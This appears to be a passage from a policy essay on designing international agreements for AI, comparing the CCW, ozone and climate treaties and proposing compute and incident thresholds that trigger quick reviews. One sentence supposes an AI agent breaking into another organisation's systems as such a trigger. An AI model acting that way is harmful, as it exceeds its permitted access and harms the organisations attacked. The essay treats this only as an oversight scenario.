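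Letting a majority vote to open talks would have helped most with autonomous weapons. Article 8 of the CCW already allows this, but adopting a protocol still requires consensus. Talks can be useful even without consensus, because supporters can take a finished text to another body, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did.

The same change would not have affected chrysotile, which has always been open for discussion and is stuck at the final decision. The change could also produce treaties that the main military powers ignore. The landmine treaty suggests that such treaties do not always fail, but that a war can undo their gains. Governments could reduce the risk by combining majority votes with exit clauses, as many organisations do.

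The best single result among these cases, the protection of the ozone layer, came from a framework treaty with later protocols. This approach also fits the findings of Bernauer and colleagues, since a framework contains few specific obligations that might put countries off, and the ozone fund supplied the assistance that attracts them. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) designed the NYU roadmap for the UN Dialogue along similar lines in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They argue that scattered work on climate change, migration and health advanced only when governments brought it together in this way.

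Climate change is weak evidence for starting with a framework convention. Governments signed one in 1992, and yearly global emissions have risen considerably since. The parties have never agreed on voting rules, so they decide by consensus. The CCW is also a framework with protocols, and it has not added a protocol since 2003. The ozone treaties differed mainly in allowing the parties to tighten limits by a vote. An AI framework without a similar power could easily remain a set of principles.

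Governments could also agree on thresholds that trigger a review. For example, a designated body would have to meet within a month if a model used more than a certain amount of computing power in training, or if an AI agent broke into another organisation's systems. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but this matters less for a review than for a ban, because a false alarm leads only to a few days of meetings. On the scale of the invented example, the loss from that mistake might be 0.1 instead of 10.

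The review would have to be quick. The Montreal Protocol's four-year cycle suited chemicals that stay in the air for decades, but Finke notes that a company has built a frontier data centre in about four months. He proposes four months' notice for a country that wants to leave an agreement on AI. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, just over a quarter had a notice period of four months or less. Somebody, at present usually the developer, would also have to report that a threshold had been crossed, so a trigger would need a duty to disclose incidents and training runs, or inspectors who could find them.
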